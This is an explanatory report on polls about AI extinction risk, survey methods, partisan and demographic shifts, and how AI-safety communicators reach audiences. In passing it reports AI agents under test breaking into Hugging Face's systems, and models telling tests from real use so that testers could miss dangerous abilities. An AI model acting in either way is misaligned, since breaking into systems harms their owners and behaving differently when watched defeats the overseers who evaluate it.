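# Public opinion on superintelligence risk, and whom AI-safety communicators reach

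## Background: the risk, the people who warn of it, and how opinion and reach are measured

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some AI researchers, and many people outside the field, fear that such a system could kill everyone. Extinction risk is the chance that AI does so. "Existential risk" also includes outcomes that people survive, such as permanently losing control over their own future or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. Pollsters have asked the public about these dangers, mostly in the United States, and a fairly small number of organisations and individuals try to persuade the public to take them seriously.

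Superintelligence has no fixed threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, calls for a ban on its development in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute describes systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and says that many leading AI companies aim to build them in the coming decade. Its press release for the statement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, uses "most cognitive tasks" instead. A pollster who has only one sentence to explain the word has to choose between these thresholds.

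Polls ask about two main ways AI could cause harm, through people who misuse it and through AI systems that act on their own. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found evidence of misuse already. Criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks, and in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The second risk is usually called loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. On evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They also noted that models now more often distinguish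 tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

When people are asked only whether AI might end humanity, their answers don't show how they think it would happen. One person who answers yes may be thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot, and another of a machine that nobody can switch off. If the question is about "worry" over AI in general, those who answer yes also include people who have lost work to it.

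### Who does the warning

An AI-safety communicator is a person or organisation that explains the risks of advanced AI to people outside the research field. Much of the early writing on those risks appeared on LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and technology. The network around the forum is called the rationalist community, and it overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

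In *EA Survey 2019*, Moss reported that 14% of the effective altruists surveyed had first heard of the movement from somebody they knew, 9.6% from LessWrong, and 9.6% from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that also runs a podcast of long interviews. Podcasts were the first source for 15.2% of those who got involved in 2020, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. *EA Survey 2022* found that LessWrong had become less common as a first source, while podcasts and 80,000 Hours had become more common. In that survey, 18.4% of men had come through a personal contact, compared with 30.2% of everyone else, which suggests that men were relatively more likely to come through sources such as forums and podcasts. These surveys cover effective altruism as a whole, of which AI risk is one part, and they leave out people who came across the same material and lost interest.

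Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a leading rationalist blog, are also younger than American adults overall. They averaged 37.6 years old in the blog's 2025 survey, against 50.0 for adults in the 2024 General Social Survey. The comparison comes from *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, whose author had an AI model write much of the analysis and tells readers to be suspicious of it.

The narrowness was partly a choice. *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, an advice page for would-be communicators, describes a community that was long very cautious about publicity, "possibly too much so", because its members feared that clumsy outreach would discredit the subject or attract misdirected mass attention. Rob Miles, who makes explainer videos on YouTube, has a rule that any video he releases must be the best on its particular topic in some respect or for some audience. Such a rule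 produces a small number of careful videos. The advice page also lists material in languages such as Chinese and Russian as a gap that newcomers could fill.

By late 2025 the field had changed. *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* (2025), a list compiled by a member of the 80,000 Hours video team, includes the team's own YouTube channel, AI in Context, as well as documentary makers and daily TikTok explainers. It mentions newcomers with experience of Netflix pitches and political campaigns, and records a French-speaking exception to the English-speaking pattern. In the 2020 survey of effective altruists, 17 people said they first heard of the movement through a YouTube channel, and nine of them named one of two French channels, Science4All and Monsieur Phi. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the first audience depended partly on who happened to be making videos.

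### How a poll is made

Pollsters estimate what 260 million American adults think by asking about a thousand of them. The estimate's reliability depends a good deal on how they recruit those people.

In a probability sample, the pollster picks respondents at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so each person has a known chance of selection. Many American polling organisations now draw addresses from the Postal Service's list of homes and invite the residents by post to join a panel that occasionally answers questions online. In an opt-in panel, people instead sign themselves up, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys, and the pollster later adjusts the results to resemble the population.

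Pollsters call that adjustment weighting, and they apply it to probability samples too. Suppose graduates make up 35% of adults but 50% of a poll's respondents. The pollster then counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. If 40% of the graduates and 60% of the others say they worry about AI, the raw figure is 50% and the weighted figure is 53%. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster has measured. If heavy internet users join opt-in panels more readily and view AI differently from others of the same age, sex and schooling, weighting by those traits won't remove the resulting bias. Bailey and Brick (2024), in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, add that people without internet access have no chance of entering an opt-in panel, so the pollster has no responses from them to weight up.

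The margin of error measures the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual formula is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In a poll of 1,000 people who split evenly on a question, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points either way. If the pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within that distance of the true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. For a subgroup of 250, say the under-30s in the same poll, the margin is about 6 points.

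The margin-of-error formula uses only a percentage and the number of respondents. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) explains that it therefore misses three other sources of error: people missing from the sampling list, people who decline to answer, and people who misunderstand the question or misreport their views. A pollster could ask a million people a loaded question and get a tiny margin of error around a misleading number. *Questionnaire design* (2020) gives an example from a January 2003 Pew survey, in which 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Polls on AI and extinction taken weeks apart have differed by more than those 25 points.

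Hidden polling errors are easiest to measure in elections, where a count follows the poll. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, G. Elliott Morris compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin of error, compared with the 5% expected from sampling error alone. He concludes that a stated margin of ±3 is in practice closer to ±6. Some of the extra error comes from guessing who will vote, which a poll on AI does not have to do. But nobody ever counts how many people actually fear extinction, so a poll on that question can be badly wrong for years without anyone finding out.

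The best available substitute is to ask about things the government already knows. For *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults in 2021, about half from three probability panels and half from three opt-in sources, and compared the answers with 28 official benchmarks. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, the opt-in error was 11.2 points, on a slightly shorter list of benchmarks. Much of the error seems to come from what Pew calls bogus respondents, who say yes to nearly everything. Of the opt-in respondents, 8% answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Bogus respondents would presumably also say yes if asked whether AI might end humanity.

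Some respondents in recent online surveys may be AI agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran a survey with hidden checks for AI agents on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed the checks, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of humans who took the survey in person. The suspect respondents also viewed using AI to fill in surveys more favorably than the others did, so automated answers can bias results on questions about AI. Nobody has shown which way they would bias answers about extinction.

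Probability samples can still be biased. Bailey, in his half of Bailey and Brick's brief, points out that some prominent political polls get answers from only 1% or 2% of the people they contact. At such low response rates, inviting people at random no longer produces a random set of respondents. In one Pew poll he examined, the share with postgraduate degrees was 12 points too high before weighting. Pew's benchmark study found that all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, a sign that they hold too many politically engaged people.

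A printed margin of error does not reliably show whether a poll is opt-in. PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* passes on the advice to treat a missing margin as a red flag, but many opt-in polls print one. The professional body of American pollsters considers that practice "misleading", as Langer (2026) reminded its members in *Opt-in Online Research*.

To show that worry has risen, a pollster has to repeat the same wording at a similar place in the questionnaire, as Pew Research Center advises, because earlier questions affect the answers to later ones. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run comparable data on AI are rare, and that two recurring surveys by the polling firm YouGov are among the few sources. YouGov uses online panels, and Langer recounts how it had to apologise for a 2024 survey on churchgoing in Britain after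 finding that it had not switched on some of its fraud filters. The firm estimated that this changed the main result by a few points, which would be enough to create a false trend or hide a real one in a series that moves by a few points a year.

### How reach is counted

Reach is the number and kind of people who encounter a message. For video, the most convenient measure is the view, which is one play that meets the platform's rule for counting. A view doesn't record who watched or for how long. Viewer-minutes account for watching time, with one viewer-minute equal to one minute of video watched by one viewer. For example, 100,000 people who each watch ten minutes of a documentary produce a million viewer-minutes, as do a million people who each watch a one-minute clip. Whether those two audiences are equally valuable is a matter of opinion. Some analysts therefore multiply the minutes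 by subjective scores for the audience, the fidelity of the message and its alignment with AI safety, and call the result quality-adjusted viewer-minutes.

Neither figure is a number of people. A comment reproduced in *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* says that one French video with nearly five million views had plausibly reached more than 10% of French adults. That would require nearly every view to come from a different adult living in France. But someone who watches in two sittings may count twice, and two people watching together may count once. The count also includes teenagers and viewers in Brussels and Montreal. The true share, which the view count can't establish, could be well under 10%. A survey of French adults could measure it.

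View counts do not show whether a message changed anyone's mind. Asking a channel's subscribers whether they worry about AI does not help much, since many subscribed because they were already worried. The usual solution is a message test, in which researchers randomly assign people to see different texts or videos, ask everyone the same questions afterwards, and compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the message. Random assignment also makes a representative sample less important. Joe Ripberger explains in his lecture notes, *Sampling II*, that an opt-in panel may overstate how many people hold an opinion and still give a fair estimate of how far a text shifts it. The test cannot reproduce the choice to watch, because participants are shown material that they might otherwise scroll past.

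### From a stated worry to an action

Polls are reasonably good at measuring stated worry about AI, but stated worry reveals little about salience, which is how much the issue matters to a person compared with other issues. Someone who tells a pollster she is very concerned that AI could wipe out humanity may not have thought about AI before the call, and may choose her senator based on rents and hospital bills. Pollsters can measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country or to rank several problems.

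A communicator first has to reach people, and a channel can reach many young men who like programming without reaching other groups. Someone who sees a video may not change her views, because she already agreed or because the presenter annoyed her. Persuasion is the change in views that the message causes, and message tests usually measure it within minutes, well before people have had time to forget. Action comes last, and can mean voting, writing to a legislator, donating, signing a petition or changing careers.

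People can agree with a position in a poll without having heard of the campaign for it or caring enough to act. The Future of Life Institute published an American poll alongside its statement, in which 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That share of American adults would be about 170 million people. The statement, which anyone in the world can sign, has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Most of the 170 million have presumably never heard of the statement, which would be a failure of reach. Some will have seen it and not cared enough to sign, and others perhaps agreed with the pollster mainly because the question sounded sensible. The two totals do not show how many people are in each group.

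## How worry about AI ending humanity has moved since 2023

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. YouGov has repeated the question several times since, changing only "AI" to "artificial intelligence (AI)". The table combines the very and somewhat concerned.

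| Interviews | Sample | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

The November 2023 figure is from a short YouGov (2023) poll, and MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reported the late 2024 figure. Both 2025 figures are from a YouGov (2025) article, and the last row is from YouGov (2026).

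Most of these polls are small, so some of the changes between them are noise. YouGov gives the April 2026 poll a margin of error of 3.8 points. The formula for a simple random sample would give 3.0, but YouGov's weights are very uneven (one respondent counted as five people, another as a twentieth of one), which makes the sample less informative. The margin for the difference between two such polls is √(3.8² + 3.8²), or 5.4 points. Both the fall from 43% to 36% during 2024 and the recovery to 43% by June 2025 are larger than that. The two-point change between June 2025 and April 2026 could easily be chance. From April 2023 to April 2026, the net change was a fall of one point.

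The share of Americans who say they are very concerned has barely changed. It was 19% in April 2023, 18% that November, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026, though these may not be the same people each time. The share who were unsure rose from 13% in April 2023 to 18% in April 2026. Among those who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023 and 54% in April 2026.

YouGov has not always asked this question at the same place in the questionnaire. In the first poll it followed a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After critics pointed this out, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens on 7–11 April 2023. It asked first about human extinction in general, listed AI among nine possible causes, and did not ask the 10% who thought AI could not end humanity how concerned they were. The result was again 46%, which suggests that the earlier question had no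 large effect, although a poll of 1,000 could miss an effect of three or four points. In April 2026 the question came after a long series of items on deepfakes, surveillance, job losses and conscious machines. YouGov has also asked separately about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned, but that result doesn't belong in the series because the question doesn't mention AI.

In September 2026, YouGov published *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares political groups. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the new poll, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Each poll included about 300 liberals, so random sampling could produce a difference of roughly 10 points but is unlikely to explain a rise of 19.

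If liberals make up about three in ten American adults, the rise among them alone adds nearly six points to the national figure. That would bring it to around 50%, provided that moderates answer as they did in 2023. This is a rough estimate, not a poll result, and moderates may well have moved too. But 50% would be only five points above the April reading, about the smallest difference that two polls of this size can detect. So the case that fear of extinction reached a new high in 2026 depends heavily on liberals.

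### Other questions that pollsters have repeated

Several pollsters have repeated broader questions about whether AI does harm. These are a useful check on whether the 2024 dip and 2025 recovery were real, though they don't measure fear of extinction.

The best match is a yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup, in which nearly four in ten American adults now say that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year before. Semafor reported that the rise followed two years of improving attitudes, so a different firm, asking a different question, also found that attitudes improved and then worsened. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 70% describe themselves as somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, so unfamiliarity does not explain the decline.

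YouGov's broader question about AI's effect on society helps to date the turn. The share of Americans who expect a negative effect rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026. More specific worries followed the same course. The share very concerned about deepfakes, for example, rose from 58% in March 2025 to 63% in June 2025 and was still 63% in April 2026. Worry rose on many questions about AI at once in the first half of 2025 and then levelled off.

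Over a similar period, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of American adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The 2026 poll surveyed 1,397 adults, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. The share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%, while the share with no answer fell from 18% to 11%. On balance, more of the new pessimism came from people who had previously had no view than from people who had been hopeful. Even as pessimism grew, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% over the same eleven months.

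The longest series comes from Pew Research Center's probability panel. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. It did not dip in 2024, but the question may be too blunt to detect a small decline in worry, because someone who was never excited about AI would still be more concerned than excited if her worry faded a little. Only 9% of adults are now more excited than concerned.

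OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and YouGov first asked about extinction in April 2023, during a public argument over whether to pause AI development. If fear of extinction moved at all like the general concern Pew measured, it had risen sharply just before YouGov's first poll, so that poll's 46% was already high. A YouGov series that began in 2021 would probably show a clear rise.

The monthly Reuters/Ipsos poll has asked about AI's impact on society only since March 2026, so it shows little about how opinion has changed since 2023. In the four days to 20 September, 39% of 1,277 adults thought the impact was negative, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was the highest figure so far, up from 36% in August, but a three-point difference is within the sampling error of two polls of this size.

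There is much less data from outside the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a rise in Britain after a week of warnings in September 2026, but worry about AI's impact is broader than worry about extinction. No pollster appears to have asked people in any other country about AI and extinction repeatedly in the same words. The closest evidence is a single survey that Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, with more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Between 55% and 65%, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, the Ukrainian news site Irtafax reported in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The worry is therefore not limited to Americans, but whether it has grown in Germany or Spain is unknown.

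### Whether the issue is becoming partisan

Five years ago, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. The parties have since changed places, according to Pew's figures for people who are more concerned than excited, which count independents with the party they lean towards.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
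| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

National concern about AI ending humanity has been flat since 2023 only because the parties moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties barely changed. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce employment over the next 20 years has risen from 58% in 2024 to 75% now, while the share of Republicans went from 70% to 68%.

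One explanation is that people base their view of AI on their view of the president. Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, supports developing AI quickly. This explanation fits the trend among Democrats, whose concern jumped in 2023 along with Republicans', stayed flat in 2024 and had risen again by the 2025 survey. It fits Republicans less well, because their concern had already fallen by four points before Trump returned, although most of their decline came later.

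YouGov's extinction question shows only half of Pew's pattern. Liberals moved by 19 points, close to the 18-point rise Pew found among liberal Democrats, but conservatives did not move. Perhaps some conservatives have come to like AI in daily life, or at least the AI industry, while still suspecting that AI could end very badly. The two firms also classify people differently, since YouGov's conservatives include some who are not Republicans. And some people who called themselves liberal in 2026 may have called themselves moderate in 2023. A pollster who interviews new people each time can't tell whether people changed their minds or their labels.

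Two YouGov polls from the same week in September seem to conflict on how far opinion has split by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews for The Economist on 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, concluded that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". In that survey, the pessimists who stood out were people who expected AI to take jobs.

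Much of this disagreement probably depends on which answers one counts. The American part of the Politico survey grouped voters by their 2024 vote. *Poll* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Blaze, reported that 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and stressed how close the two sides were. They were also close on "moderate" risk, at 27% of the right and 29% of the left, but on "significant" risk the figures were 17% and 26%. Together, the three answers total 61% on the right and 72% on the left, so clear majorities of both see at least a moderate risk, with a gap of 11 points. According to Irtafax, Politico observed that wariness about fast AI development crosses party lines more easily in Europe and Canada than in the United States.

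The partisan gap also depends on the question. In a June and July 2026 probability-panel survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts those shares at 45% and 38% a few months earlier, so the gap on this question did not widen.

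Together, the polls suggest a new partisan gap. Democrats, especially liberals, have become more worried, while Republicans have become more relaxed about AI in general. Worry is still not confined to one party, since 44% of conservatives tell YouGov they are concerned about AI ending the human race.

### Age, gender and use of AI

The clearest age difference comes from YouGov's second poll of April 2023, in which 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Young people were also more worried about human extinction in general, by 62% to 29%. There was no age gap on nuclear weapons and world war, but there was a gap of about the same size on asteroids and alien invasion. The gap on aliens is a reason to be a little suspicious of these results, because bogus respondents would report such a worry, and opt-in panels are least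 accurate for young people.

On broader questions the age pattern is inconsistent. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The order reversed in April 2026 when YouGov asked which words described people's feelings about AI, with 53% of the oldest group and 39% of the youngest choosing "concerned". Pew Research Center interviewed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that about half or more in every age group were more concerned than excited. Older people do care about AI, but they may worry about other parts of it.

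Women are more pessimistic about AI than men. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, half of women expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 23% a positive one, compared with 40% and 39% of men. Women were also more likely to describe themselves as scared (27% to 19%). These answers concern AI in general, and the gender gap may differ for worry about extinction.

In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Similarly, MarketingProfs reported that in late 2024 concern reached 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points above the average. Yet frequent users are the most optimistic about nearly everything else. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, while 27% expected it to be bad. In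 the summer of 2026, Annenberg found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of non-users.

The same people could show both patterns, since someone impressed by a tool may expect it to do more good and more harm. The link between use and fear may also have been specific to early 2023, when regular users were a small group and probably young, and young people were more afraid of extinction anyway. No later poll in the series settles this.

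Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools and studies on reasoning, measured how worried Americans were about 16 possible harms from AI and built a statistical model to predict their answers from their characteristics. The model explained about 8% of the variation in people's answers. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect, while gender and spirituality had small ones. Travis M., who wrote the technical report, dates the data to October 2025.

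An 8% share sounds as if demographics hardly matter, which seems to contradict gaps of 17 or 30 points. It doesn't, because variance is an unforgiving measure. Suppose two groups of equal size, in which shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ say they are worried. Group membership then explains this fraction of the variance in a yes-or-no answer:

$$R^2 = \frac{\left(\frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}\right)^2}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

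where p̄ is the average of the two shares. For liberals at 61% and conservatives at 44%, the result is 2.9%. Even the age gap of 2023, with 60% in one group and 30% in the other, comes to only 9%. A trait can therefore divide the population quite visibly and still be nearly useless for guessing what a given person thinks. For someone planning a campaign, the low figure means that worried people are spread across every group.

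The finding on politics is harder to reconcile with the model. Either the split between liberals and conservatives opened mostly after October 2025, or it is specific to extinction and is obscured in a study of 16 harms. Pew's figures suggest that the first possibility is not the whole explanation, since general concern was 13 points higher among Republicans in 2023 but the parties were level by 2025.

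### The incidents and warnings of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). NDTV (September 2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, another leading AI company, in the second week of September and warned that AI could kill all humans. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), an essay in favour of slowing AI development.

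Much of the movement in the polls happened before any of these July and September events, so they cannot explain it, although they may still have frightened the public. YouGov's extinction figure had risen from 36% to 45% by the beginning of April 2026. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise was complete by the end of March. When Pew finished its interviews on 28 June, Democrats were already seven points more concerned than Republicans.

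The Annenberg survey is the best available baseline for the summer, because 1,241 respondents answered it in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended the day before OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents. Between the two rounds, the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12 points over the same months, with increases in both parties, so opinion could move quickly even though overall expectations of AI did not.

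There is little evidence from after the breach. Reuters and Ipsos found that 36% of respondents viewed AI's present impact on society negatively in August, several weeks after the public learned of OpenAI's part in the breach, and 39% did after the September warnings. Neither figure suggests a sudden shift in opinion, but people could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to this question. The 19-point rise among liberals is even harder to date, because it rests on one reading in 2023 and one in 2026 and could have happened at any time in between.

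The events may have affected the polls through news coverage. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be a far larger audience than any AI-safety channel has. The British rise after the same week of warnings fits this explanation, since Britons read much of the same news and do not vote for or against Trump. However, Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's essay came so close together that no poll taken afterwards can separate their effects from one another or from the effect of the coverage.

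Worry about jobs is a rival explanation. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other respects. Polls differ on whether workers have become more worried about their own jobs. In YouGov's surveys, the share of workers concerned about losing work or pay to AI has stayed between 34% and 36% since July 2023, while fear of extinction fell and rose again. Quinnipiac found that the share of employed people worried about their job becoming obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. Expectations for the economy as a whole have worsened more clearly, especially among Democrats. People who expect AI to put millions out of work may well answer every other question about AI more pessimistically, including whether it will end humanity.

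The events of summer 2026 came too late to have caused the 2025 rise in worry. Even when an event came before a rise, timing alone can't show that it was the cause, because too much else happened in the same weeks. A stronger test needs a survey that is already running when news breaks. The pollster can then compare people interviewed just before with people interviewed just after, who should differ in little except what they have heard. Annenberg came close by accident, because it conducted half of its summer interviews between 7 and 19 July. Three days of that period came after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but the public had not yet learned whose agents were behind it.

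## Why polls taken weeks apart report anything from a quarter to three-quarters of people worried

Between June and October 2026, four American polls asked whether AI might wipe out humanity, and their headline figures were 27%, 63%, 73% and 33%. The 27% comes from a poll by The Argument, an online magazine, and is the share of registered voters who thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 63% comes from the American part of the survey that Public First ran for Politico. It combines the 17% who called that outcome "almost certain", the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*).

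In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the latest poll, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. According to the method note in The Pulse of NH's reprint of the article, Ipsos interviewed members of its probability panel and put several of the questions to only half of them.

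The table adds YouGov's reading from April. It paraphrases YouGov's question, and the other questions follow the published summaries.

| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April | 1,099 adult citizens, opt-in panel | How concerned people are that AI will bring about the end of the human race | 18% very concerned, 45% very or somewhat concerned, 18% not sure |
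| The Argument, from Jain | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico, from The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Adults | How concerned people are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |
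| ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos | 9 to 13 October | 2,545 adults, probability panel | How high the risk is of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

### Where the pollster draws the line

Most of the spread depends on which answers the headline figure includes. Quinnipiac adds the somewhat concerned to the very concerned, and reports of the Politico poll add "moderate" to the two stronger answers. The Quinnipiac, Politico and ABC polls, taken within about a month of one another, found fairly similar shares of American adults choosing the strongest answers: 38%, 37% and 33%, respectively.

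ABC's headline figure leaves out anyone who chose a middle answer. Its questions about AI's benefits evidently had one. On whether AI would make people more productive, 20% saw a "big chance" and 38% saw little or no chance, which leaves about 42% in between. The questions about risks probably had the same three options. If 30% chose the middle answer on extinction, ABC News could have included them and reported the same 63% as Politico.

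The 27% in The Argument's poll is harder to compare with the other results. The poll's interviews ended more than a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and three months before the September warnings. The poll also covered only registered voters, who are older on average than all adults. Older people were less afraid of extinction in a 2023 YouGov poll. The same question put to all adults in September might have produced a higher figure.

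Sampling error could account for much of the remaining five-point gap between Quinnipiac's 38% in September and ABC's 33%. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported a margin of error of 4.1 points for 963 registered voters in July. If its September margin was similar, chance would usually produce a gap of no more than about five points.

The type of sample explains little of the difference between polls. Quinnipiac's interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers in July, and presumably did so again in September. If so, its September poll and ABC's both used probability samples, yet their headline figures differ by 40 points.

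### Concern, likelihood and time

A respondent who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 15% would have to tell The Argument that extinction is not likely. She could also tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned and ABC that the risk is high without contradicting herself, because a 15% chance of everyone dying is a good reason to worry. Concern depends on both how likely something seems and how bad it would be, and a question about likelihood leaves out how bad it would be.

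In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 46% of people were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely, although one would expect concern to be far more common. The answers differed more for other causes. For example, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. On AI, many people may give the same rough answer to both questions.

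That makes The Argument's 27% more puzzling, since YouGov found 44% on a similar question three years earlier. One possible reason is that the polls covered different populations. Another is that YouGov's total includes people who chose "somewhat likely", a weak commitment that may seem modest on a scale running down to "impossible".

The labels also affect how one country compares with another. In the six-country Politico survey, Americans are about as likely as their neighbours and allies to see at least a moderate risk, but more likely to choose the most extreme answer, "almost certain". Among Americans, 17% chose it, while Irtafax reports an average of 12% across all six countries, so the other five must average about 11%. The share who chose "moderate" was 26% both in the United States and on average.

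None of these answers is a numerical probability. A person who picks "moderate risk" could have 1% in mind, or 40%. Even "almost certain" depends on how far ahead the person is looking, and the published summaries of the 2026 questions give no deadline. In 2023, 18% of YouGov's respondents thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within ten years, and 51% thought so within a thousand. Someone who assumes that humanity will end someday, and finds machines a plausible cause, can choose a high answer without expecting it to happen in their lifetime.

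### Suggestion and agreement

People worry more about extinction when a pollster names a cause. In its second 2023 poll, before mentioning any particular threat, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and 83% were concerned about at least one of the nine.

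Logically, the general worry should be at least as common as any particular one. YouGov calls the opposite pattern an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, since someone asked about nuclear weapons ending humanity may just report that nuclear weapons worry her. Similarly, people who dislike AI for other reasons can be counted as worried that it will cause extinction.

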